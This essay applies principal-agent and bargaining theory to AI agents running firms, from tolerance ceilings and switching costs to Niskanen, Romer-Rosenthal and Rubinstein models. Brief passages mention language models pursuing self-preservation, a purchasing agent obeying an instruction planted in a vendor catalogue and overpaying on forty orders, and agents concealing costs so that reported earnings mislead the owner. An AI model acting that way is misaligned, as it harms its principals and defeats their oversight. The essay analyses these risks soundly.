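# Outside options and agency loss: how much misdirection a principal accepts from AI agents

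## The claim, its terms and a first calculation

In a principal-agent relationship, a principal delegates work to an agent, who has some freedom in how to do it. The principal might be an owner, a voter or a state, and the agent might be an employee, a government department or an AI system. Agents seldom do exactly what their principals would have chosen, and economists and political scientists call the shortfall agency loss. Principals put up with some agency loss because doing without the agent would often leave them worse off. How much they will put up with depends on their outside option, or fallback, which is what they would get by ending the arrangement and taking the best alternative.

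The idea comes from bargaining theory and the study of bureaucracy, and it has become disputed in discussions of AI because it can support opposite conclusions. If people can always go back to human workers, they cannot lose more to AI agents' misdirection than the AI's advantage over those workers. That is reassuring while the advantage is small, but if AI agents become vastly more productive than people, principals could suffer vast losses and still be better off keeping the agents.

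### A firm that could go back to human staff

AI already manages some small businesses. The research startup Andon Labs put a version of the AI model Claude in charge of a San Francisco shop with human employees. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) recounts that Claude fired a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but the firing was delayed because the employee handbook had dropped out of Claude's working memory. Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026) reports that another startup, Skyfall AI, wants to buy an online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it.

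In a larger, imaginary case, the owner of a mail-order firm has handed management and most of the work to AI agents. With human managers and staff, the firm would earn the owner $1 million a year, which is the fallback, H. With AI agents that did exactly what the owner wanted, it would earn $2 million a year after paying for the AI, which is the faithful value, V. In practice, the agents do some things the owner would not have chosen, and the owner gets $1.6 million. The missing $400,000 is the agency loss, L.

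The economic terms here come largely from Jensen and Meckling (1976). *Theory of the Firm* defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do a job and gives it some power to decide. The paper divides the "agency costs" of this relationship into monitoring (what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent), bonding (what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour) and residual loss (the harm to the principal from whatever divergence remains). L corresponds to the residual loss. Spending on monitoring uses up the same margin, though. If the mail-order owner pays $100,000 a year for audits, human staff become the better deal at a residual loss $100,000 lower than before.

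Jensen and Meckling were writing about managers, who have a taste for comfort and perquisites. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have comparable interests. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point to experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had assigned, including self-preservation. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but that residual loss remains because the principal cannot specify the whole objective and the agent acts on information the principal never sees. In their example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20%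 above the market price before the monthly review. The calculation below applies under either view, because a misdirected dollar is the same loss to the owner whether the cause is a planted instruction or the agent's own scheme.

### The staying condition and the ceiling

The owner does better by keeping the AI agents, or at least no worse, as long as

V − L ≥ H,

which rearranges to

L ≤ V − H.

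The right-hand side is the value gap, the advantage of a faithful AI-run firm over the human-run one. It is also the tolerance ceiling, the largest loss at which the owner still prefers to stay. For the mail-order firm it is $1 million a year, so an owner losing $400,000 or even $900,000 a year has no reason to leave.

A $900,000 loss can be acceptable because the owner cannot choose V, the result a perfectly faithful agent would deliver. The owner can choose only between the agents as they are and the human staff. Jensen and Meckling similarly objected to critics who measured the corporation against a world of costless obedience. In their account, too, an owner takes on agency costs only where the benefits of the relationship outweigh them. *The Logic of Delegation* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1991) likewise describes the delegation of political power as bringing both large productivity gains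 and opportunities for agency loss.

To compare firms or tasks of different size, divide by V. Write k for the value ratio, V divided by H. The ceiling as a share of the faithful value is then

L/V ≤ 1 − H/V = 1 − 1/k.

With the fallback held at $1 million a year:

| Value ratio k | Faithful value V | Ceiling in dollars | Ceiling as a share of V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | $1.1 million | $0.1 million | 9% |
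| 2 | $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 10 | $10 million | $9 million | 90% |
| 100 | $100 million | $99 million | 99% |

The two right-hand columns behave very differently. In dollars the ceiling has no upper limit, since it grows one for one with V. As a share it can approach 100% but never pass it, provided H is not negative. Between k = 10 and k = 100 the share creeps up by nine percentage points while the dollar figure grows elevenfold, so it matters a good deal which of the two somebody has in mind when they call the tolerable loss "bounded". (If the firm could not survive at all without AI, H would be zero and k would have no finite value. The difference V − H still works in that case.)

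At the ceiling, the owner in every row of the table receives $1 million, the same amount human staff would have earned for the owner. An owner who can leave freely, and who judges correctly when to do so, never ends up worse off than with the fallback. In the bottom row, that owner is no poorer for having hired the AI, even though $99 million a year goes to purposes the owner did not choose.

At the other end of the table, where k is close to 1, the ceiling is low enough that ordinary sloppiness could exceed it. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how much of the principal's intent is lost when AI agents delegate to one another in a chain and each handover loses 3%. The loss is about 14% after five handovers and about 26% after ten. The 3% is illustrative, since nobody has measured it, and a share of intent is not quite a share of value. If the two did match, a five-step chain would be worth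 keeping only if k exceeded about 1.16, and a ten-step chain only if it exceeded about 1.36. With k at 2, neither loss would come close to driving the owner away.

### Tolerated, actual and believed loss

The ceiling depends on the owner's alternatives. It gives the loss the owner would bear, but does not by itself determine how much loss occurs. An example from Rauba and colleagues, with one addition, shows the difference. An employer hires a miner to dig for gold and cannot observe how hard the miner works. The find is worth $2,000 two times in three if the miner works hard, but only one time in three if the miner slacks. Otherwise it is worth $500. On a fixed wage, which falls to zero in the example, the miner slacks and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. A miner who worked hard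 without a bonus would bring in $1,500 on average, so the shortfall is $500 under the fixed wage and about $67 with the bonus.

Now suppose the employer could lease out the mine for $600. The tolerance ceiling is then $900 under either contract. The actual shortfall is well below that in both cases, and changing the pay scheme cuts it by a factor of more than seven without moving the ceiling. How much principals actually lose to their agents depends on incentives and monitoring and, for an AI system, presumably on how its developer trained it. The fallback limits the loss only if the loss reaches the ceiling.

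The owner's decision to stay or leave depends on what the owner believes about the loss, which can differ from the actual loss. Rauba and colleagues group the causes of mistaken beliefs into the two standard categories: hidden action, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and hidden information, where the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. In the purchasing example, the firm overpaid from the first order but had no reason to think it was losing anything until the monthly review.

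The staying condition compares H with V − L, which is the amount the owner receives. An owner who can see the receipts and has a fair idea of what human staff would earn therefore doesn't need to know V or L separately. But receipts can overstate what the owner is really getting. Suppose the mail-order firm's books show the usual $1.6 million, but the agents have skipped maintenance and made promises to customers that will eventually cost $700,000 for each year of operation. The owner is really getting $900,000. The actual loss is $1.1 million, which is above the $1 million ceiling, but the owner believes it is $400,000 and stays. So the guarantee of receiving at least H holds for principals who judge correctly, and for others it depends on how accurate their information is.

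Firms sometimes act on the comparison once they have better information. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes companies that replaced staff with AI and then reversed course. The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service representatives again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that its reliance on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short of expectations. Nobody has a good count of such reversals. These two are poor examples of agency loss in the strict sense, because the companies misjudged V: the AI tools seem to have been less capable than they had assumed. Still, they show that the fallback is a real option for some firms at present.

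### What it costs to leave

So far the owner could walk away for nothing. In practice, going back to human staff means recruiting and training them and rebuilding the systems they need. Call this one-off expense the switching cost, S. Once the AI is in place, leaving brings the owner only H − S, so the staying condition loosens to

L ≤ V − H + S.

All four quantities have to cover the same period. If returning to human staff would cost the mail-order owner $900,000, and the owner spreads that over three years without discounting, S is $300,000 a year and the ceiling rises from $1 million to $1.3 million. At the new ceiling the owner receives $700,000 a year, less than the human-run firm would have earned without the AI. If annual losses were between $1 million and $1.3 million, an owner who foresaw them would refuse to install the AI agents, but an owner who had already installed them would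 keep them. If S were larger than H, the owner might keep the agents even if the firm was losing money, because returning to human staff would lose more.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) describe the same pattern in ordinary markets. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, they analyse a customer who has already bought from one seller and would pay s to switch to another. If the rival offers to sell at its own cost, the incumbent can charge almost that cost plus s. An incumbent with lower costs than the rival therefore earns a margin of almost its cost advantage plus the switching cost, which has the same form as V − H + S. The lecture slides *Recognizing Lock-In* give this sum as a rule of thumb for valuing a customer. Most of this literature is about high prices, but Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers can exploit locked-in customers just as well through low quality. That is closer to the case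 of an AI agent whose price stays the same while its service gets worse.

In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, sellers who expect to profit from a locked-in customer compete for that customer beforehand and cut the initial price by exactly s, so over both periods the customer pays no more than if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer do not think real markets usually work so well, since sellers may spend the expected profit on marketing instead, and lock-in tends to soften competition.

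The sums can be large for organisations. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, cites a study in which installing an enterprise resource planning system (software that runs a company's core operations) cost eleven times the purchase price of the software, mostly because of consultants, retraining and new infrastructure. Returning from AI to people also has costs. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports a survey by the testing company SHL of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Of those whose employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 8% would not return on any terms. A permanent pay rise lowers H year after year, whereas recruitment and training costs belong in S, but both raise the ceiling.

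Jensen and Meckling also tied the *actual* divergence to the cost of replacing the manager. They expected the divergence to be small where the job needs little knowledge specific to the firm, the owner can easily evaluate performance, and finding a successor costs little. This prediction about L itself does not follow from the staying condition alone.

Whether the loss reaches the ceiling depends on who can make offers and on what happens while the two sides disagree. An agent that can make its principal a single take-it-or-leave-it offer may capture the whole gap, while one that has to haggle may get much less. The height of the ceiling depends on k, and economists disagree widely about how large k may become. It also depends on H, which the table held at $1 million. If a firm lets its experienced people go, its human fallback may be worth only $500,000 after a few years. With V still at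 $2 million, the ceiling would then rise to $1.5 million, and the owner's guaranteed income would halve.

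## 1950 to 1982: take-it-or-leave-it offers

The mail-order owner would accept an agency loss of up to $1 million a year. The actual loss depends partly on how the two sides bargain. In the classic solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, they split the difference. Economists studying government departments and school boards later analyzed a harsher case, in which only one side can make a proposal.

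### Nash's even split

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on the terms. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He measured each person's gain relative to their disagreement payoff, which is what that person gets if the two fail to cooperate.

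Nash laid down conditions that a settlement between two bargainers should meet, rather than modeling their offers and replies. They should never settle on a bargain if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are exactly symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain bargain, they should still choose it when some of the others become unavailable. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions and selects the same bargain whatever units each person's gains are measured in. That rule selects the bargain with the largest product of the two gains.

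The proof starts by rescaling the gains so that the bargain with the largest product gives each person 1. No available bargain can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1), weighted heavily towards (1, 1), would have a product above 1. All the available bargains therefore fit inside a symmetrical region in which (1, 1) is the best equal split. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from that region, and the condition about striking out alternatives ensures that (1, 1) is still selected when the region is reduced to the original set.

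In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, including a ball that Bill values at 2 and Jack at 1. Bill still gives Jack the ball in Nash's solution, because this raises the product of their gains from 56 to 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. With the ball included, they gain 12 and 5.

When the two can pay each other in money, the rule becomes simpler still: each makes the same money profit over the disagreement payoff. Suppose the mail-order owner would get $1 million from human staff if there were no deal, the agents' side would get nothing, and every dollar the owner loses is a dollar gained for the agents' purposes. Each side then gains $500,000. The agency loss is half the ceiling,

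L = (V − H)/2,

and the owner keeps $1.5 million. If whoever controls the agents could earn $200,000 by putting them to work elsewhere, only $800,000 is left to divide, and the loss rises to $600,000.

With V at $100 million and H still at $1 million, the owner gets $50.5 million under an even split but only $1 million at the ceiling. The split therefore matters a lot when the value gap is large, and Nash's even split follows from his assumption of equal bargaining skill. His model also has only one kind of disagreement, whereas later bargaining theorists distinguished a temporary deadlock from leaving for good. It describes terms both sides know, which fits a supplier openly setting conditions better than an agent misbehaving in secret.

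Now suppose the agents' side can make a single offer that the owner can only accept or reject. The owner accepts an offer that leaves them $1,000,001, because that is a dollar more than they would get with human staff, and the loss is the whole gap less a dollar. The owner gains almost nothing from the AI's productivity, and only a better fallback helps. If human staff could earn an extra $100,000, the owner's income would rise by the full $100,000, compared with $50,000 under an even split.

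### A bureau with an all-or-nothing budget

William Niskanen, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thought that government bureaus could make offers of this kind. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) observed that a bureau promises a total output in return for a total budget, rather than selling its output by the unit. This gives it the same power as a monopolist who offers customers all or nothing. Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get, because salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. He thought budget size was an adequate proxy even for the aims of officials who mainly want to make changes in the public interest.

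Niskanen expanded the model into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, in 1971. In its simplest version, one more unit of output is worth a − bQ to the sponsor (the legislature or other body that pays), where Q is the amount already supplied, and every unit costs c. The sponsor does best by buying units until the last one is worth just what it costs. The efficient output is therefore

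Q = (a − c)/b.

A budget-maximising bureau goes further. The sponsor will pay anything up to the total value of the output, which is aQ − bQ²/2, and the bureau needs at least cQ to deliver what it promised. The budget is largest where the two are equal, at

Q = 2(a − c)/b,

which is exactly twice the efficient amount.

For example, a town pays a bureau to clear snow. The value of an hour's ploughing starts at $150 and falls steadily by $1 with each hour, and every hour costs $100. The town would do best to buy 50 hours, which are worth $6,250, cost $5,000 and leave it $1,250 better off. The bureau instead offers 100 hours for $10,000, or none at all. Since 100 hours are worth exactly $10,000 to the town, it has no reason to refuse, but it gains nothing.

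The missing $1,250 goes toward the second 50 hours, which cost $5,000 and are worth only $3,750. The town has lost the entire value gap to waste, and nobody at the bureau keeps any of it. As Niskanen pointed out, an analyst looking for padding would find none, because the bureau supplies its 100 hours at the lowest possible cost.

The doubling holds only while a is less than 2c. If the first hour of ploughing were worth $300, the efficient amount would be 200 hours, but doubling it to 400 would add nothing to the budget after the 300th hour, when further ploughing has no value. The bureau therefore stops at 300 hours, where the budget peaks at $45,000. Those hours cost $30,000, which leaves the bureau $15,000 for things like unnecessary staff. The town's gain is again zero, out of a possible $20,000. The excess is smaller when unit costs rise with output, as in Niskanen's own numerical example,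 where the bureau produces about two-thirds more than a competitive industry would.

Niskanen concluded in the book that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsors. One of his remedies was to let bureaus take over each other's work, since a sponsor who can easily switch suppliers will not pay much more than cost.

### The sponsor can bargain too

Niskanen's sponsor is passive. It tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found this odd because a sensible buyer would try to get a good deal, and because in real budgeting the legislature makes the final decision. Niskanen justified it by arguing that committees whose members want more of a service than the legislature as a whole does put take-it-or-leave-it budgets to the full chamber.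 Miller and Moe replied that much of the blame would then belong to the committee system, and noted that research on budgeting had stressed how frugal appropriations committees were.

They kept the budget-maximising bureau but gave it a more active buyer, a committee with the same preferences as the whole legislature, which pays a flat price per unit and decides how many units to buy. In one version the committee announces beforehand how much it would buy at each price. In the other it keeps this to itself and requires the bureau to state first how much it would supply at each price. Their formulas, applied to the town whose first hour of ploughing is worth $300, give very different results:

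| How the town buys | Hours | Town's net gain | Agency loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing budget | 300 | $0 | $20,000 |
| By the hour, town reveals its demand | 150 at $150 | $11,250 | $8,750 |
| By the hour, town conceals its demand | 200 at $100 | $20,000 | $0 |

A bureau that knows the town's demand sets the price that brings in the most money, $150, and the town buys fewer than the efficient 200 hours. A bureau that does not know the demand cannot do better than to promise as many hours as each price would pay for, which reveals its true costs. The town then buys the efficient 200 hours at cost. The tolerance ceiling stays at $20,000 because costs, benefits and the fallback do not change. In the less snowbound town, where the first hour is worth $150, paying by the hour is enough to produce the efficient 50 hours.

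The result with concealed demand is as idealized as Niskanen's. It requires a committee that can hide its demand and a bureau that takes the price as given and doesn't try to guess what the committee would pay. Miller and Moe conceded that their conditions were unrealistic, but considered them no more so than those of the standard model of perfect competition.

Niskanen later softened his model. According to a summary on adambrown.info, his article *Bureaucrats and Politicians* has officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is what remains after paying for the output, and accepts that legislators can monitor bureaus, though they do so only to a limited extent because monitoring is costly. Kiewiet and McCubbins were among those who later tried to show that Congress does control the bureaucracy.

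Miller and Moe thought the all-or-nothing account suited votes on local school budgets, where the electorate is large and fairly passive and the school board alone decides what goes on the ballot.

### The agenda setter

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) modelled take-it-or-leave-it votes on budgets. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law, which might be last year's budget or zero. The setter knows what voters want and proposes the largest budget that will pass.

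Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is 100 and the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. A reversion of 80 is 20 too low, so the voter will accept a budget up to 20 too high, and the setter proposes 120. With a reversion of 0, the voter will accept up to 200. In general, if the reversion is below the ideal, the limit is twice the ideal minus the reversion. Once the reversion reaches 100, the setter can get no more than the reversion. In the first two cases, the voter ends up exactly as well off as if the proposal had failed, like a principal at the tolerance ceiling.

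A worse fallback therefore produces a bigger budget. Voters can be better off when the school board may levy some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. Romer and Rosenthal also gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The best size for the new bridge should not depend on the state of the old one, but voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is more dilapidated. Congress was then considering "zero-base" reviews, which would make federal programmes justify their budgets from nothing every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that for programmes a majority would never let die, such reviews might strengthen the agencies they were supposed to discipline.

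Romer and Rosenthal allowed for a setter that has an ideal budget rather than always wanting more. If that ideal is 130 and the reversion is 0, the setter proposes 130, although 200 would pass. If the reversion is 80, the voter's fallback holds the budget down to 120, the most that would pass.

### Oregon's school budgets in 1971

Oregon was a good place to test the model. A school district there could levy a set amount each year without a vote, calculated from a base that went back to its 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. Anything more needed the voters' approval. Superintendents in 1971 could not change their district's base, and the bases varied widely. In many districts the permitted amount was zero.

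Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Their statistical model related proposed spending per student to family income, the tax cost of school spending to a household, the number of students per family and the reversion. It also included a threshold meant to represent the spending needed to keep schools open. The setter's threat becomes stronger when the reversion is below this threshold. They estimated the threshold from the spending data at about $211 per student, when the average proposal was $957. Districts with reversions just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it, though given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be between about 4% and 25%.

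The effect is in the direction the agenda-setter model predicts, but it is modest. In the example above, the budget rises by two-thirds when the reversion falls from 80 to 0, and most parents presumably dislike closed schools even more than symmetrical preferences imply. But the comparison is a little unfair to the model, because districts just above the threshold also had poor fallbacks and may also have been spending more than voters wanted. The 14.3% measures only the extra effect of a threatened closure, so the total excess over voters' ideal budgets could be larger.

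Above the threshold, proposals rose by about 1.8% for every 10% increase in the reversion, although in the simple model they should fall. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had already extended the model to uncertain turnout, and in that version proposals can rise or fall as the reversion rises. The finding therefore neither refutes nor supports the theory.

Voters also misjudged their fallback. State aid averaged $229 per student, and a district received it even if its budget failed. Ladha and colleagues inferred from spending patterns, not from a survey, that voters overlooked about 97% of this money. Superintendents could therefore add the aid to the budget that voters thought they were approving, which raised proposals by roughly 30%. Voters' ignorance of the aid also made the threat of closure more credible than it should have been. Had they known about it, nearly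 all the districts would have been above the threshold. Much of the setters' power seems to have come from this mistake, because the loss that principals will tolerate depends on what they believe the fallback is worth.

Superintendents were also poorly informed. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would win every vote narrowly, but 42 of the 111 first proposals failed. Of the districts where they failed, 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. The law allowed up to six votes that year, so a proposal was not strictly take-it-or-leave-it.

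Voters gained little by rejecting a budget. Sixteen of the 42 superintendents put the same budget to the vote again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. On average, the second proposal was $973 per student, down from $985. In Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 version of the model, the setter plans a series of declining proposals, but Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suspected that as closure approaches, more of the people with the most to lose turn out to vote. In a Michigan district that another researcher had surveyed, an identical budget passed on the second attempt after more women with school-age children came to vote.

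The close votes are some evidence for the model. A typical first proposal got about 53.5% of the vote, and by the study's estimates, asking for $50 too much per student would have cut that to 44.6%. Closed schools were the alternative in many districts, so superintendents should have won easily if they had asked only for what the typical voter wanted. The votes may also have been close because some people voted no in the expectation of a second ballot. Ladha and colleagues assumed that voters did not think ahead in this way.

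### The safety net of 1987

The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reports that Oregon schools had closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused to fund them. In May 1987, the state's voters approved a measure that let districts levy property taxes up to the last amount their own voters had approved (Ballotpedia, *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*). This "safety net" raised the reversion in many districts from little or nothing to roughly the previous year's budget.

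Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, used the change to retest the agenda-setter model, comparing the years before 1987 with 1987 to 1990. They found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. This comparison over time complements the 1971 study, where low-reversion districts may have differed from the others in ways the statistics did not capture. However, Oregon's economy had been sluggish in the years around the reform, which could have made voters less generous under either rule.

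By late September 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 15% of its pupils, were operating under the safety net. After voters in Hillsboro turned down a $2.5 million levy, the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports. The superintendent in Gresham complained that the net had given communities "a false sense of security". In the agenda-setter model, that sense of security lets voters refuse a budget they would otherwise have accepted.

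It is harder to judge whether the voters who refused were better off. Some may have wanted a smaller school system, and others may have overestimated what a frozen levy would buy. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reported that 48 districts had fallen into the safety net by May 1989. The Josephine County district had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier and no physical education, music or art teachers. The net fixed the levy in dollars while school costs kept rising, so a district that stayed on it had a worse fallback every year. Its superintendent's threat would therefore have regained some of its force.

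## 1982 onward: bargaining by offer and counter-offer

A take-it-or-leave-it offer gives an agent the whole value gap only if the principal believes the offer is final. A principal who dislikes the terms can usually propose others, and the agent must then consider them or go without a deal. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which either side can always answer an offer with a counter-offer. Other economists added an outside option to the model and found that the option often has no effect on the terms.

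### Dividing a dollar

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the game as a stylised version of haggling in a bazaar. Two players have a dollar to divide. Player 1 proposes a division. Player 2 can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make a counter-offer one period later. Player 1 then has the same choice, and they continue to alternate until one of them accepts. Past offers bind neither player and there is no deadline, so they could disagree forever and get nothing. They have a reason to settle because they are impatient. A dollar that arrives one period from now is worth only δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, is a little below 1.

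Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out when the time came. This condition rules out most "final" offers. If player 2 refuses one, player 1 does better to hear the counter-offer than to walk away with nothing, and player 2 knows this.

The solution takes only a few lines. Suppose that whoever is making the offer can get a share x. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one period later and gets x then, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. The proposer keeps the rest, so

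x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 cents and the other player 47.4. With 0.99, they get 50.25 and 49.75. If offers follow one another quickly, δ is close to 1 and the split is close to even. The players agree on the first offer, and counter-offers affect its terms only because either player could make one.

This derivation assumes that x has a single value. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that it does. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer can get in any equilibrium. A responder can get at most δM by refusing, so the proposer can always secure 1 − δM, and m is at least that much. A responder can also get at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. Both inequalities hold only if M and m equal 1/(1 + δ).

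Equally patient players therefore end up with Nash's even split of the dollar, but unequal patience changes the shares. When offers follow quickly, player 1 gets

r₂/(r₁ + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two players discount the future. An owner who discounts at 10% a year and faces a counterpart who discounts at 5% gets a third. A counterpart who loses nothing by waiting gets practically everything.

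Other changes to the rules have larger effects. If each period of delay costs each player a fixed sum instead of a percentage, the player with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the dollar, however small the difference in cost. If the players can divide the dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein thought this second problem rarely matters in applications, but the even split still depends on fine details of the rules.

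### When a fallback makes no difference

Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, considers an economist negotiating pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university clearly has to pay at least as much as the second. It is less obvious whether it has to pay more, or whether the rival offer raises the economist's pay at all.

Suppose the faithful value of an AI-run firm, V, is 100 and the human fallback, H, is 30. As before, the agents' side gains every dollar the owner loses, and gets nothing if the owner leaves. The agents' side makes the first offer, and the discount factor is 0.99. If there were no human staff to go back to, the owner would get 49.75.

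The owner now threatens to leave for the human staff unless the offer improves to 60. But after refusing an offer, the owner can either leave, which is worth 30, or make a counter-offer, which is worth 49.75, so the threat is not credible. The agents' side offers 49.75, as it would if there were no human staff.

With a fallback of 80, the owner would leave rather than accept 49.75, so the agents' side has to offer 80. It need not offer more, because an owner who refused 80 and made a counter-offer could get 80.20 one period later, which is worth only 79.40 today.

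Economists call this result the outside option principle. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein credit the formal version to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. A fallback affects the terms only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining without it, and then the owner gets exactly the value of the fallback. When both sides are very patient, the principal receives the larger of V/2 and H, so the agency loss is the smaller of V/2 and V − H.

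The loss therefore reaches the tolerance ceiling only when the fallback is worth at least half of V, that is, when the value ratio k is 2 or less. AI agents that improve on human staff by 20% could take the entire improvement, leaving the owner no better off than with human staff. If they multiplied the firm's value by ten, they would take 50% of that value, although the owner would tolerate a loss of 90%.

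### Three rules compared

The table gives the agency loss under each rule when V is 100 and the agents' side has no fallback of its own.

| How the two sides settle | Loss if H = 30 | Loss if H = 80 | What the owner gains if H rises by $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' side makes one final offer | 70 | 20 | $1 |
| Split the difference | 35 | 10 | 50 cents |
| Outside option principle | 50 | 20 | Nothing while H is below 50, then $1 |

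At H = 80, the owner gets 80 with or without the chance to make counter-offers. At H = 30, that chance gets the owner 20 more than a final offer would.

The last column bears on how much an owner should spend on maintaining the fallback. Suppose a training programme for human managers would raise H from 30 to 45. Under the outside option principle, this would not improve the owner's terms, though the programme might still be worth having as insurance in case the AI system failed altogether.

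The principle applies to the agents' side in the same way. If H is 30 and whoever controls the agents could earn 20 by using them elsewhere, each side would still get 50. If they could earn 60 elsewhere, they would get 60 and leave the owner 40. If both sides had fallbacks worth more than half, there would be no deal.

### Leaving for good and waiting

Splitting the difference is the correct rule in some situations. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the players want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because negotiations may break down. As these pressures become slight, both versions lead to Nash's solution, provided it uses the right disagreement payoff. When impatience is the reason for settling, that payoff is what each side gets while the dispute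 lasts, not what it would get by leaving for good.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates the difference with the sale of a house. A seller can go on living in the house while negotiating with a buyer, so the comfort of living there is a disagreement payoff and raises the price. An offer from a second buyer is an outside option, because the seller can accept it only by breaking off with the first buyer. That offer affects the price only if it is higher than what the first buyer would have paid anyway.

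The same human staff can provide either a disagreement payoff or an outside option for the owner of an AI-run firm. If the owner can bring them in during a dispute and earn 30 a year while still negotiating over the AI agents, the 30 is a disagreement payoff. The two sides split the remaining 70 equally, so the owner gets 65 a year. If going back to human staff means giving up the AI agents permanently, the 30 is an outside option and the owner gets 50. A standby team that can take over for a few weeks may therefore get an owner better terms than the option of a complete but irreversible return to human management.

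More generally, write D for what the owner gets while a dispute lasts, and suppose that the agents' side gets nothing in that time. An owner who is as patient as the other side ends up with the larger of

(V + D)/2 and H.

D can be negative. If the AI agents run the firm's systems and a dispute stops all work, the owner may still have rent and wages to pay. With D at −20 and H at 30, the owner gets 40. With D at −60, bargaining alone would give the owner 20, which is less than the fallback, so the owner gets 30. The loss is then 70, the full tolerance ceiling, even though nobody could make a final offer.

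Negotiations can also end without either side choosing to end them. For example, a regulator might ban the AI system and force the owner back to human staff. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give a formula for this case, which gives the fallback more weight when the risk is higher. If such events occurred at a rate of 10% a year, and both sides discounted the future at 10% a year, the owner's disagreement payoff would be half of H. With H at 30, that payoff would be 15 and the settlement would give the owner 57.5.

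Wickelgren's main complaint was that legal scholars split the difference without asking which kind of alternative the parties have. In one example, loosely based on an Oklahoma case, a miner has promised to put the topsoil back on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, who can get a court to enforce the promise. Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison had argued that the farmer could use this right to extract $19,000, which is the $8,000 plus half of the $22,000 saved by not doing the work. Wickelgren replied that the farmer has nothing left to sell once the soil is back. The miner can offer $8,000 and wait, because he neither pays nor digs until they settle, and the farmer can do no better than accept.

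The farmer does badly because the miner loses nothing by waiting. By contrast, Wickelgren discusses a coal supplier whose customer had promised to keep buying. If a court enforced that contract, the supplier would earn profits during the negotiations while the customer lost money every month, so the supplier could demand much more than its fallback.

### Students, buyers and sellers

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) on students at the London School of Economics who, according to Wickelgren, had not studied bargaining theory. The conventional prediction was that when one student had an outside option, the pair would treat it as a disagreement payoff and split the rest equally. The outside option principle predicted that they would ignore it unless the student who had it would otherwise leave. With the figures above, someone with a fallback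 of 30 out of 100 would get 65 under the conventional prediction and 50 under the principle. Someone with a fallback of 80 would get 90 or 80, respectively. The principle predicted the students' agreements better.

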